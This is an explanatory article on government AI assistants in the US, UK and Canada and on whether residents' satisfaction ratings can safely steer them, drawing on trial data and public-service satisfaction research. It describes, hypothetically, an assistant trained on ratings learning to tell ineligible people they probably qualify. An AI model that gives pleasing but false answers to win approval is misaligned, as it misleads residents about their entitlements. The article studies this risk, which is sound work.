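# When public satisfaction ratings become a training signal for government assistants

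## What are resident ratings, and how can they steer a government assistant?

A government assistant is an AI system, run by or for a public body, that answers residents' questions about public services, such as whether they can claim a benefit, how to renew a passport, or which tax form to send and by when. It is usually a chat box on an official website or app. Many of these chat boxes then ask the user to judge the answer by tapping a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, replying to "Was this helpful?" or picking a score. Any such judgment is a resident rating.

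Governments have long asked people what they think of websites, phone lines and service counters, mainly to find out how a service is doing. With an AI assistant, staff or software can also use these opinions to change what the assistant tells the next person. A measurement used in this way is a training signal. The term is broader here than in engineering, since it covers both signals that adjust the model itself and signals that only help staff choose among models and sets of instructions.

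Resident ratings are attractive because they cost almost nothing to collect, whereas a trained reviewer needs time and money to look up the rules and check an answer about disability benefits. But people who ask whether they qualify for a benefit usually ask because they don't know. Although they can judge whether the answer was clear, quick and polite, they often can't judge whether it was right, at least until an official decision arrives weeks later, long after they have rated it.

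### Three assistants

America.gov is the most ambitious government assistant now in public use. The White House launched it on September 29, 2026, as a single entry point to federal services. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) describes a chat box that explains how to replace a Social Security card, register to vote or compare Medicare plans, with no account needed. The National Design Studio, a White House design team, built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property, purchasing and shared technology, operates it. The assistant draws on about 29,000 government websites and runs on two commercial models, Elon Musk's Grok and Google's Gemini. Kelly (2026), writing for Google in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, said it is meant to help 100 million people.

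America.gov takes questions about eligibility, where a pleasing but wrong answer could do the most damage. The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026) lists benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility criteria among its topics, and gives the example of a user asking the minimum age for Social Security retirement benefits. The site invites people to add personal detail, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances", though it turns away some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. For now it only provides information, but the White House promises to add forms, applications and renewals by early 2027.

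Users can rate America.gov's answers, according to The News International, but it is unclear where the ratings go. *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post relaying reporting by the trade outlet Nextgov, cites a privacy page stating that the site uses no web tracking and saves no conversations. If that also applies to rated exchanges, GSA receives a thumbs-down without the question and answer it refers to, and no one can train a model on that alone. GSA could still compare rating totals to see whether users prefer one version of the assistant to another.

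Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's main website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, quietly opened it to users of the GOV.UK phone app on March 26, 2026, and officially launched it on May 14. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks after the quiet opening, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Anthropic's Claude models generate the answers. GDS designed the assistant to explain published guidance without giving advice.

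The Government Digital Service (GDS) seems to rely less on rating buttons. Its launch post describes learning from user research sessions and from monitoring how people use the service. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) covers several rounds of such research and a consent screen that explains how the team uses conversation data. Neither post mentions a rating button in the app, though the team did ask users of the 2023 prototype whether they found it useful.

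Canada's AI Answers has the simplest rating of the three. It asks "Was this helpful?" with each answer, and people who tap yes can then say how it helped, for instance by saving them a phone call or a visit to an office. The assistant searches federal websites, downloads the pages it needs and writes a short answer using OpenAI's GPT 4.1, a model now several generations old. The Canada.ca Experience Office ran three public trials between June 2025 and January 2026, and people asked 7,851 questions. In the first two trials, they asked most about immigration, work permits and visas, followed by employment insurance, pensions and tax. Experts separately scored the answers to about 30 percent of the questions for accuracy, so the office has measures of both helpfulness and accuracy. It planned a wider rollout during 2026.

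### Why agencies collect ratings

Some of this is ordinary product design, since consumer chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In the United States, an official rule also calls for feedback. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issues instructions to agencies in Circular A-11. Section 280, on customer experience, asks the agencies that serve the public most to survey people after they use a service and to report the results. President Biden reinforced the policy with an executive order in December 2021, which the White House's *Putting the Public First* (2021) presented as a way to make services responsive to the people who depend on them.

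A survey that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) submitted for approval under Section 280 is a good example of what the rule produces. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides the cases of veterans whose benefit claims the VA has denied or cut. The VA's *Board of Veterans Appeals Surveys* describes how the department emails people who in the past week have filed an appeal, had a hearing or received a decision. They have two weeks to answer a questionnaire that uses a five-point scale and takes about two minutes. The VA put the annual cost at around $13,000 for a pool of 54,360 people, or roughly 24 cents per person, and no panel of legal reviewers could check appeal decisions at that price.

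The results go immediately into a data platform that the department uses to track customer experience, where executives can follow trends in real time and local managers can act on individual complaints. Some may also appear on performance.gov, the government's public site for agency performance. The department certified that it would use the information for "general service improvement and program management purposes". It wrote that phrase for a survey about hearings and judges, possibly without a chatbot in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover one.

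One of the three questionnaires goes to people who have just learned whether they won. The department wanted to know how clear they found the Board's procedures and decisions, but a veteran who has just lost may not be able to rate clarity separately from losing. Ratings of an assistant that tells people they don't qualify would have the same problem.

GSA already has the tools to collect this kind of feedback on assistants. GSA's *Touchpoints (TP) PIA* (2024), a privacy assessment, covers a web application that GSA built to streamline customer feedback and reporting across the federal government. USAi, the assistant that GSA offers to federal staff, records thumbs up, thumbs down and comments. GSA could easily pass America.gov's ratings through the same reporting system, though this is a guess about how the systems work.

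As Bureaucracy Times noted, the executive order behind America.gov promises that AI on the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. An answer can meet those standards and still be unpopular. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reported that the order gives OMB 90 days to tell agencies how to connect their services, which puts the deadline in late December 2026. That guidance would be a sensible place to specify how agencies may use the ratings. If it doesn't, agencies will have to meet a new accuracy requirement with ready data only on satisfaction, which they have long reported.

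### From a rating to a changed answer

Ratings steer an assistant most directly through training. Suppose that 100 residents describe the same circumstances to an assistant and ask whether they can claim a heating allowance. The correct answer is no. Language models often answer inconsistently, and this one tells 50 of the residents "yes, probably" and the other 50 "no". Of those told yes, 40 tap thumbs up, compared with 20 of those told no.

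A reward model is a second model that learns from records like these to predict how people will rate an answer. Given the heating question together with a yes, it returns a score of about 0.8, because 40 of 50 people liked that answer. Given the same question with a no, it returns about 0.4. Developers then have the assistant write many answers, let the reward model score each one, and adjust the assistant's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training maximizes, on average:

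predicted rating − β × distance from the original model

The number β sets how tightly the original model holds the new one back. With a small β, the ratings pull harder.

That formula doesn't include the rules of the heating allowance. The reward model can learn who is entitled to what only from raters who knew the rules and rated accordingly. A reward model trained on expert reviewers' scores would work the same way, but it would give the false yes a low score. The difference comes from whose judgment the reward model learns to predict, not from the technique itself.

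Developers can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on examples that people liked. In the heating case, they would keep the 60 exchanges with a thumbs-up, 40 of them yes and 20 no, and train the assistant to imitate them. If it copies that mix, it says yes two-thirds of the time, up from half. If developers repeat the process and residents keep the same rating habits, the share reaches 80 percent, even though nobody decided that the assistant should mislead people about heating.

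No government is known to train a model's weights on resident ratings, so all of this is hypothetical for government assistants. The firmest evidence comes from Britain, where the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* transparency record, dated October 2025, states that GDS does not train the Claude models and uses its own sets of questions and ideal answers only for testing. GDS wrote that record before the public launch, for a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. The Canadian office's account of the trials describes prompts, searches and evaluations but does not mention training the model, which is weaker evidence than an explicit denial. Coverage of America.gov's launch mentions the rating feature without explaining how the ratings are used.

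Ratings can steer an assistant even if the team never changes the model's weights. Every assistant of this kind runs on written instructions, or prompts, that set its tone, when it refuses and how cautious it is. Suppose a team tries two prompts for a month. One produces blunt answers about eligibility, the other produces answers that open with "you may well qualify", and the second collects more thumbs-up. The team keeps the second, so residents now get softer answers because earlier residents preferred them. After a dozen such choices, the assistant may have changed a lot, even though each change looked like a routine improvement.

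Choosing between versions by their scores is well documented, but the documented scores are not resident ratings. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the team tests each change to prompts, search or models against six criteria: how closely answers stick to the retrieved guidance, relevance, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability, and the risk of embarrassing output. A change has to improve at least one of them without harming the others. User satisfaction is not on the list. The Canadian office also relies on expert scoring, along with some automated scoring. If either team added a helpfulness percentage to its criteria, resident ratings would help decide between versions without any new technology. Official notices may not make clear how feedback will be used. Britain's Department for Business and Trade is testing an assistant for exporters, and its *Privacy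 policy AI assistant trial* says the department gathers feedback to "evaluate and/or improve the AI assistant", where "improve" could cover nearly any use of ratings described in this section.

Operators can also change an assistant's instructions very quickly. When the Canadian government announced its budget on November 4, 2025, the Canada.ca Experience Office added a special prompt for budget questions within the hour. America.gov's answers also changed soon after its launch. On launch day, it answered that official assessments of the 2020 election had found no fraud large enough to alter the result. A day later, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it responded to the same question by saying that it does not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". The White House did not immediately explain the change,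 and nobody has confirmed the reason. Given the speed, a new instruction or filter seems more likely than a retrained model, and nothing links the change to ratings. But the case shows that residents can get a different answer from one day to the next with no public notice of what changed.

Ratings can also affect answers by changing the source material. Assistants like these compose answers from official web pages, so an editor who rewrites a page changes the answer. Of the ways ratings can steer an assistant, this one comes closest to being fully documented. Canadian departments improve their pages using GC Feedback, a separate tool that collects more than 3,000 comments a day from visitors to Canada.ca, and AI Answers reads those pages afresh when it responds. Both steps are documented, but the link between a particular complaint about a page and a change in a particular answer is a safe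 inference.

This looks like the healthiest use of public feedback. An editor who learns that a page confuses people can clarify it, but the department still has to publish the rules as they stand. The Canadian trials turned up good examples, such as a page with outdated directions for submitting forms, though that problem came to light through expert review rather than thumbs ratings. Some risk remains, because a page that tells many readers they don't qualify may get poor ratings however well it is written, and an editor who wants a better score could move the discouraging part further down.

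Ratings could also steer an assistant less visibly, through contracts. An agency could require a supplier to keep positive ratings above 80 percent, or pay a bonus for them, and leave the method to the supplier. The supplier might then retrain a model, rewrite prompts or soften refusals, and the agency might never learn which. No such clause has come to light for any of the three assistants, so this is a prediction, but a plausible one, because agencies can change models fairly easily. Canada's office describes its system as "model-independent", and America.gov already runs on models from two competing companies. An agency that compared those models by thumbs-up and gave more traffic to the winner would be using ratings as a training signal, and every vendor would soon learn that higher ratings bring more traffic.

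Finally, ratings can come from people other than residents using the government assistant, because the companies that supply these models also sell chatbots to the public and learn from how people use them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of developers' privacy policies, found that companies with other large products, including Google and Meta, disclose that they may use customers' data from those products to train language models or personalize chatbots. ConductAtlas' *Feedback Data Retention and Use*, a third-party summary of Google's notice for the consumer version of Gemini, reports that Google staff may keep and review a conversation after a user rates it, in order to improve the AI. Those terms govern the consumer product and don't show what Google may do with exchanges on America.gov. Still, a government that licenses a model also gets whatever behavior came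 from the vendor's earlier training.

Data protection does little about a model's tendency to please. According to the Government Digital Service's (GDS) *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, Anthropic trains its model separately and has no access to residents' questions, because the model runs inside accounts that GDS controls. This keeps residents' conversations out of Anthropic's training, but it cannot undo any such tendency that the model picked up before GDS installed it. GDS would have to find it by checking the model's answers against the guidance.

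## Do satisfaction scores track whether an answer is correct?

Ratings can push an assistant toward correct answers only if residents rate correct answers higher than wrong ones. No agency is known to have published an answer-by-answer comparison of ratings and correctness for a government assistant. But researchers have spent almost fifty years comparing people's satisfaction with other public services to the quality of those services, and Canada and Britain have released both accuracy and satisfaction figures for their assistants.

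### How people arrive at a score

Two people can get the same service and rate it differently because they expected different things. Someone who assumes a government chatbot will be useless may be delighted by a plain, adequate answer, while someone used to the best commercial chatbots may find the same answer poor. Researchers call this idea the expectancy-disconfirmation model. "Disconfirmation" is the gap between what people expected and what they think they got. In its simplest form:

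satisfaction = a × performance + b × expectation + c × (performance − expectation)

The letters a, b and c are weights that researchers estimate from survey answers. Suppose two residents get the same answer and both judge it to be worth 6 out of 10, but one expected a 4 and the other an 8. If c is 0.5 and b is zero, the first resident's satisfaction is two points higher.

"Performance" in this formula means performance as the person perceives it. People can judge fairly accurately whether a street is dirty, but their perception of an answer about disability benefits can be far from the truth. The formula has no separate term for whether the answer was true.

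Marketing researchers had used the model for decades before Gregg Van Ryzin, a public administration scholar, applied it to city services. *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services* (2004) used a survey of New Yorkers and found that expectations, and especially the gap between expectations and performance, helped explain how satisfied people were. *Testing the expectancy disconfirmation model of citizen satisfaction with local government* (2006) followed up with a national online panel and measured the gap in two ways. The results supported the model when the gap was calculated by subtracting expectations from performance, but not when it was measured by people's own sense of whether the service had beaten their expectations.

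That discrepancy matters because if the gap is only performance minus expectation, it adds no information beyond those two numbers. The formula can then be rewritten as (a + c) × performance + (b − c) × expectation.

Surveys also leave the direction of cause unclear, since satisfied people may misremember what they expected. *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy‐Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction* (Van Ryzin, 2013) therefore used an experiment, in which 964 participants read a press release from an invented city called Hometown. Half read that budget cuts might leave the streets dirtier than they would like, and half read that the city would keep up its usual standards. Everyone then saw a photograph of a Hometown street, either nearly clean or lightly littered, and rated their satisfaction with the city government. Those shown the cleaner street were more satisfied. The press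 release had no detectable effect, alone or combined with the photograph. The experiment therefore supported the theory's claim that satisfaction depends on performance, but not its claim that satisfaction also depends on how performance compares with expectations.

FORRT, an open-science group that records attempts to repeat published studies, lists two for Van Ryzin's experiment. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory"*, repeated it in Chinese cities, including Hong Kong, and their results supported the original. The other attempt had mixed results. It reproduced the original pattern twice, but a third version showed people the photograph before the press release. In that version, people who had seen the same clean street gave the city an average of 3.8 out of 7 if they then read the gloomy press release, and 5.7 if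 they read the confident one.

This last result is relevant to chatbots because residents also read other text between getting an answer and rating it. In Canada's AI Answers, a warning that AI can make mistakes appears under each reply. If such a warning lowers ratings, a team that picks designs by their ratings would have a reason to shrink or remove it, even though doing so wouldn't improve the answers. Nobody has tested whether these warnings affect ratings of a government assistant.

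Politics can also affect scores. León-Cázares, Mok and Petrovsky (2017), in *Citizen Expectations and Satisfaction in a Young Democracy*, surveyed adults in Guadalajara, Mexico, and found that the model's predictions held in a place where many people distrust the government. They also found that supporters of the politicians in charge of a service were somewhat more satisfied with it, other things being equal. America.gov's ratings could easily have the same bias, since press coverage has tied the site closely to President Trump. If GSA randomly assigned users to two versions of the assistant and compared their ratings, the bias would mostly cancel out because both groups would have the same political mix. It would remain in comparisons between years, or between topics that attract different groups of people.

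The way satisfaction scores are presented can also affect how people interpret them. Olsen (2015), in *Citizen (Dis)satisfaction*, ran two experiments on a representative sample of 3,443 Danes, giving some of them a satisfaction rate for hospital patients and others the equivalent dissatisfaction rate. People thought worse of a hospital service when told that 10 percent of patients were dissatisfied than when told that 90 percent were satisfied. Participants who had worked in a hospital, or who had seen such figures before, reacted less strongly. Agency managers may also react less strongly, but an assistant with "65 percent positive feedback" still sounds better than one that 35 percent of raters found unhelpful.

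### Comparing scores with measured quality

American cities took up citizen surveys in the 1970s partly as a cheap way to measure how well they were doing. The political scientist Brian Stipak was an early skeptic. In *Are there sensible ways to analyze and use subjective indicators* (1979), he asked how far anyone could rely on residents' opinions to judge urban services, and he warned elsewhere that cities might misuse satisfaction as a performance measure. Brown and Coulter (1983) and Janet Kelly (2003) were among those who later compared satisfaction with performance directly. Thau, Mikkelsen and Favero (2025) review this research in *The Effect of Performance Failures on User Satisfaction* and report that these early studies found weak or insignificant links between the two.

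Later work is more favorable to satisfaction scores. Thau and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Zhang and others as support for a strong relationship. But they point out that most of the studies able to show cause and effect used invented scenarios, like the one about Hometown. A participant who has seen one photograph of a street has almost nothing else to go on, so the photograph drives the rating. Real users' ratings also reflect years of experience, opinions about the government and unrelated events earlier that day.

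Thau and colleagues were able to test real users because a crime came to light during a survey. Denmark's National Board of Social Services gives grants to charities, social enterprises and local authorities, and has to survey them and report the results to its ministry. Its 2018 survey opened on October 1. On October 9, news broke that a senior employee had embezzled 117 million kroner, about $18 million, over some 25 years. Some of that money should have gone to the organizations filling in the survey. The story became one of the biggest in Denmark that year.

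The researchers compared organizations that answered before the news with those that answered after it. Because early and late responders might differ anyway, the researchers estimated the usual difference from the same dates in the 2020 survey and subtracted it. On a scale from 0 to 100, satisfaction fell by one point, which could easily be due to chance. After they also adjusted for the kinds of organization and person responding, the estimate became a rise of about two points, which could also be due to chance. The data are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 7.5 points on the first estimate, or 5 on the second.

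A charity whose application went smoothly could reasonably give the Board the same score as before despite the embezzlement, and the survey reached only organizations that had won some funding. But the respondents were well placed to react. Many had dealt with the Board for years and employed people with master's degrees, and they depended on its money. If their scores barely moved, an agency shouldn't count on satisfaction scores to reveal a serious failure.

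Part of the reason may be that people's views of a public body change slowly. *A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction* followed 654 people in Hong Kong through four survey rounds and found their attitudes about satisfaction fairly stable. A rating given seconds after one chatbot reply should be more sensitive to that reply than a survey about a whole agency, so the municipal research is an imperfect guide to chatbots, and figures from actual assistants are more valuable.

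### The Canadian trials

The Canada.ca Experience Office published experts' accuracy scores and residents' ratings for all three public trials of AI Answers. Accuracy rose slightly from one trial to the next, while positive feedback fell by more than a quarter.

| | Trial 1 (June–July 2025) | Trial 2 (October–November 2025) | Trial 3 (December 2025–January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
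| Positive feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Web pages inviting people to try it | 2 | 12 | 112 |

Almost everything else changed along with the assistant's accuracy, so the figures can't show that residents liked it less because it had become more accurate. In the first trial, people came to the assistant from the page where they sign in to government accounts. In the second, randomly selected visitors to 12 pages saw an invitation. In the third, banners appeared on pages about employment insurance, public service pay and pensions, Indian status, and flu and measles. The third group was therefore asking different questions, and was probably made up of different people. The office describes the 65 percent as strong and mentions "the shift to more complex partner topics" when reporting it.

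The office also doesn't state how many people left ratings, and neither does Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025), the original post about the first trial. If only 20 people rated the assistant in each trial, the whole fall from 88 to 65 percent could be chance. With 50 raters per trial, chance probably wouldn't explain the whole fall, but it could still explain either step alone. With several hundred, both steps would almost certainly be real. A trial with 3,222 questions could have produced any of these numbers of raters, since most people ignore rating buttons.

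The safest conclusion is that accuracy stayed high and may have risen slightly. The rise from 94 to 95 percent is within sampling error whether experts evaluated 800 questions from the first trial, as the original post says, or about 230 questions (13 percent of the trial's total), as the later account says. The smaller number fits the office's overall figure, that experts evaluated 30 percent of questions across the three trials. The third trial's score also includes 174 evaluations by software, which scored answers similar to ones already checked.

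Another of the office's measures rose much more clearly. The share of answers its evaluators labeled "golden", meaning fully correct and useful, went from 66 percent in the first trial to 80.5 percent in the second. Over the same period, positive feedback fell by 11 points. The ratings did not reflect the marked improvement the experts saw in both correctness and usefulness, perhaps because the questions were harder or the users more demanding. This is still a serious problem for using ratings as a training signal, because a team that saw only the ratings would have concluded that its changes were making the assistant worse and might have reversed them.

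A rough calculation from the published percentages also suggests that most thumbs-down ratings were for accurate answers. Of every 100 people who rated answers in the third trial, about 35 said the answer wasn't helpful. At the trial's error rate, only about 3 of the 100 had received an inaccurate answer. Even if all 3 tapped no, the other 32 complaints were about answers that the experts would have scored as accurate. This assumes that rated answers contained errors about as often as the rest, and people who get a wrong answer may well be more likely to complain. But errors could account for half of the complaints only if the error rate among rated answers were several times the average.

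Those 32 people may have had good reasons. An accurate answer can be vague, or can link to a general page when the person needs a particular form. Evaluators in the third trial complained about such links more than about anything else. "No" is a fair reply to "Was this helpful?" when an answer is true but useless. The replies become a problem only when a team treats them as evidence about accuracy.

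The office could settle much of this with data it probably already has. Using answers that received both an expert score and a rating, it could compare how often residents approved of accurate and inaccurate answers. If approval were much lower for inaccurate answers on the same topic, ratings would be informative about correctness. The office's published results don't include that comparison. The Government of Canada's (2026) advice to departments building AI help tools treats user approval and accuracy as separate measures. It defines success by how many people report that the tool solved their problem and by how accurate the answers are, not by how many people use it.

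### The British pilots

Britain has published less about satisfaction, but *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports two pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and a later one in the GOV.UK app with 641. Accuracy rose during the work from 76 percent in the team's earliest benchmark to 90 percent. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73 percent found the assistant useful and 64 percent were satisfied with it.

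The 64 percent represents about 29 of the 45 survey respondents. Even if the 45 were a random sample of app users, the true figure for all of them could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 78 percent. The post gives no satisfaction figure for the web pilot, so readers can't tell whether satisfaction rose along with accuracy. The assistant would look mediocre if a team reported only its satisfaction score, but excellent if the team reported only its accuracy.

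Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question, which residents would struggle to notice. For example, a parent who asks about free childcare might get a clear, confident reply that correctly explains the working hours required but omits the income limit, and nothing in the reply would show that it was incomplete.

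GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and the team asked 144 participants for feedback on answers delivered at four speeds and in three formats. Satisfaction rose when answers arrived faster. The post doesn't report by how much, but the team simulated the speeds, so the rise can't have come from a better model producing better answers.

That result matters because the team describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which the newest models are more powerful but slower. If GDS chose between two models by their ratings alone, a fast model that was right 85 percent of the time might well beat a slow one that was right 90 percent of the time, because every user notices the wait and few can detect the extra errors. GDS instead accepted slower answers, on the grounds that accuracy matters most. It is also considering showing each answer while the assistant is still writing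 it. Users liked this in testing, but the team would have to redesign some of its safety checks.

### What residents can judge, and when

Economists use the term "credence goods" for services whose quality customers can't assess even after buying them. The usual example is car repair, where the driver has to take the mechanic's word that the old part was worn out. Advice about eligibility is similar, because the person asking usually doesn't know the rule.

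An official decision may expose a mistake after the user has rated the answer, but sometimes there is no decision. Someone wrongly told they don't qualify may not apply, and so may never learn of the mistake.

Besides speed, clarity and tone, people can judge on the spot whether the assistant answered at all. GOV.UK Chat now answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope, and people who ask the other 12 percent can see that they got no answer. People can also see whether an answer includes a link. *What we heard* (2025), Digital Government Hub's summary of a Canadian government survey of more than 1,500 people, reports that respondents considered simple citations and clear labels essential for trusting AI-generated content. A citation makes an answer easier to check, but it probably also makes people more confident in answers they never check, including wrong ones.

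Designers of government assistants pay close attention to these visible qualities, with good reason. In *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a talk published by the Canada School of Public Service, product manager Gil Côté explained that AI Answers aims for no more than four sentences and gives one link, because a list of links leaves people wondering which to trust. Côté also said that people who misunderstand eligibility criteria or filing dates can make costly mistakes. Keeping answers short can conflict with preventing those mistakes. Four sentences are easy to read, but a benefit with six conditions is hard to fit into them, and readers won't know which conditions the assistant left out. The link is meant to supply the missing information, but it only helps people who follow it.

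Human advisers can also be courteous but inaccurate. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US Internal Revenue Service, sends its staff to walk-in tax centers to ask questions and check the answers. *Taxpayer Experience at the Taxpayer Assistance Centers Could Be Improved*, its audit of the 2004 filing season, found employees professional and courteous at 98 percent of the 125 centers visited. The accuracy rate for their answers was far lower, somewhere between the 51 percent found in 2002 and the 70 percent found in 2003.

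More recent audits found the same kind of problem on a smaller scale. TIGTA (2025) sent auditors on 28 visits and got help on 19, but eight auditors received inaccurate or incomplete answers to tax law questions. Bramwell (2026), in *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*, reported that inspectors failed to get full assistance on 30 of 91 visits. The reasons included closed offices, security guards who turned them away, and wrong or partial answers. Any taxpayer would complain about a closed office, but they would need to know tax law to object to the answers.

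In a 2010 survey, TIGTA found that most people who visited the centers about their tax accounts were generally satisfied. This doesn't directly contradict the accuracy findings, because the survey covered a different year and people with problems in their own accounts, who can often tell whether those problems have been resolved. No one has compared individual visitors' satisfaction with the accuracy of the answers they received.

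The Office of the Auditor General of Canada phoned the Canada Revenue Agency's contact centers over four months in 2025 and asked general questions. Answers about business tax or benefits were accurate just over 54 percent of the time, and answers about individual tax only 17 percent. The agency responded in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), pointing out that the 17 percent came from 50 calls and that general enquiries make up only about a fifth of all calls. Even with a generous margin of error for such a small sample, most of the answers were wrong. The agency added that general questions are harder because the answer often depends on the caller's circumstances and on changing rules. AI Answers and GOV.UK Chat can't see anyone's tax or benefit account, so they get only general questions.

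Some questions let residents check the answer within minutes. Côté described signing in to an account as by far the most common problem people have with the Canadian government online. Someone who follows the assistant's instructions and gets in knows they were right, so a thumbs-up after that is decent evidence. This may partly explain why the first Canadian trial, which recruited people on the sign-in page, had the best ratings, though the office hasn't published ratings by topic. But the same button also collects ratings of answers that residents can't check quickly, and a team that pools all the ratings can't tell which residents tested the advice and which just liked how it sounded.

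## Do people give lower ratings when the decision goes against them?

Residents who can't tell whether an answer is correct can still tell whether it is good news. Outcome favorability is the extent to which a decision or answer gives people what they wanted, whether or not it is correct. No government is known to have compared ratings of an assistant's welcome and unwelcome answers, so the best evidence comes from services run by people. When a decision in those services goes against someone, they usually rate the whole experience lower. It is harder to tell why, because they may be disappointed or may have been treated worse.

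### British disability claimants

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit for the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. An assessor usually asks claimants how their condition affects everyday life before the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides the claim. When the pandemic stopped face-to-face assessments in March 2020, DWP switched to telephone assessments. It hired the research organization NatCen to ask claimants about them. *Claimant experience of telephone-based health assessments for PIP, ESA and UC* (Marcinkiewicz, Lucey and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 837 PIP claimants two to four months after their calls. When the researchers drew their sample, 51 percent had been awarded the benefit, 34 percent had been turned down, and 16 percent had no recorded decision, though some of that last group may have received one before the interview.

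| | Won the benefit | No recorded decision | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the conduct of the assessment | 88% | 79% | 51% |
| Felt the assessor listened and understood | 90% | 83% | 59% |
| Felt able to explain how their condition affects them | 87% | 81% | 58% |
| Found the information sent beforehand helpful | 88% | 83% | 75% |
| Would prefer a telephone assessment in future | 62% | 49% | 18% |

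The question about information is a useful check because DWP or its contractor sent that information, usually in a letter, before anyone knew how the claim would end. There is no sign that people who later lost got worse letters, yet they were 13 percentage points less likely than those who won to call the information helpful. The obvious explanation is that a bad result makes people remember everything that led up to it less favorably, and the researchers warn that the decision may have affected people's later views.

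But the same letter can also be more useful to some people than to others. Of the people who lost, 47 percent had been through a face-to-face assessment before, compared with 57 percent of those who won, and newcomers were more likely to want to know what the assessment would cover. Someone who went into the call unprepared may have described their condition badly and lost for that reason. If so, the letter was less helpful to them, and they would have said so even before the decision.

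The 37-point gap in satisfaction has the same ambiguity. An assessor who doesn't listen may miss important facts, so a bad assessment can produce both a low rating and a refusal. Health may also contribute to the gap. Claimants with mental health conditions were less satisfied than others (69 percent against 78 percent), and the researchers did not adjust the satisfaction figures for such differences.

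The researchers used a statistical model to adjust the figures on telephone assessments for age, gender, health conditions and previous experience of assessments. The gap hardly changed. Winners had an estimated 61 percent chance of preferring the telephone, compared with 17 percent for losers. None of the other four factors made a significant difference once the model included the decision. But the model did not include how well the call had gone, and people who have just lost by telephone have a sensible reason to try something else next time.

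The claimants with no recorded decision look like a way to separate these explanations, since most of them were rating the assessment without knowing the result. Their 79 percent satisfaction is much closer to the winners' score than to the losers'. But this group contained both future winners and future losers. Suppose that 60 percent of them went on to win, the same share as among the decided cases. If hearing the decision never changed anyone's opinion, the group's satisfaction should be:

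0.6 × 88 + 0.4 × 51 = about 73 percent

The actual figure was six points higher, but the group had only about 130 people, so chance could explain the difference. For the question about information, the same calculation gives 83 percent, which matches the survey result exactly. The undecided group's answers are therefore roughly what we would expect if the decision had no effect on people's answers. But the same pattern would appear if good news had raised the winners' ratings and bad news had lowered the losers' by amounts that balanced out. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking the same claimants before and after they hear the decision, but in this study each person was surveyed only once.

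NatCen also surveyed 1,146 people after telephone assessments of their capability for work, which affect how much they receive from two other benefits, Universal Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. None of them had received an unfavourable decision, because the assessors had found 72 percent unfit for any work-related activity and the rest were waiting for a further assessment in person. Satisfaction was 94 percent, and 97 percent felt that the assessor had listened. These were different people claiming different benefits, so the comparison with PIP is loose, but it fits the idea that ratings are high when a service gives almost no one bad news.

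A larger survey found an even closer link between people's views of the result and of the assessor. Ipsos surveyed 7,262 claimants in spring 2023 for DWP's *Health Assessment Channels Research* (2024). Only 44 percent of PIP claimants who knew their result were satisfied with it, compared with 69 percent for Employment and Support Allowance and 71 percent for Universal Credit. PIP claimants were also less positive about the assessment itself. The difference was small for specific acts, such as whether the assessor had explained their role (88 percent, against 91 and 90 percent), and larger for judgements about the assessor's thinking, such as whether the assessor had understood their application form (65 percent, against 79 percent for both other benefits).

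According to DWP, 80 percent of people who were satisfied with their result felt that the assessor had understood their condition, compared with 13 percent of those who were dissatisfied. The report may have these percentages the wrong way round, because 61 percent of all respondents felt understood. That is possible only if nearly everyone else in the survey did too. The numbers fit much better if 80 percent of those who felt understood were satisfied with their result, compared with 11 percent of those who did not feel understood. On either reading, people rarely separated the two judgments.

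Ipsos also interviewed 60 of the claimants at length. One young woman said she had been glad to have her assessment by telephone because it was easier on her legs. She changed her mind after the decision letter arrived with a score of zero for every activity, and began to think that an assessor who could see her struggling might have scored her differently.

Her second opinion may have been the better one. If she did struggle with those activities, the zeros were evidence that the call had failed to convey it. So a lower rating after a refusal is not always just resentment at the outcome. Neither survey checked whether the decisions were correct, and some of the unhappy claimants may have been entitled to the money. But a satisfaction score doesn't distinguish between people upset about a wrong refusal and people upset about a correct one.

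### Veterans who ask for a second look

The U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has noticed the same pattern and drawn a practical conclusion from it. Veterans who disagree with a decision on their claim can ask for a higher-level review, in which a more senior employee looks for an error or takes a different view of the case. The VA emails them a survey after the new decision. Its quarterly notes on the results appear in *Veterans Benefits Administration*, a preview copy of a federal web page whose final wording may differ.

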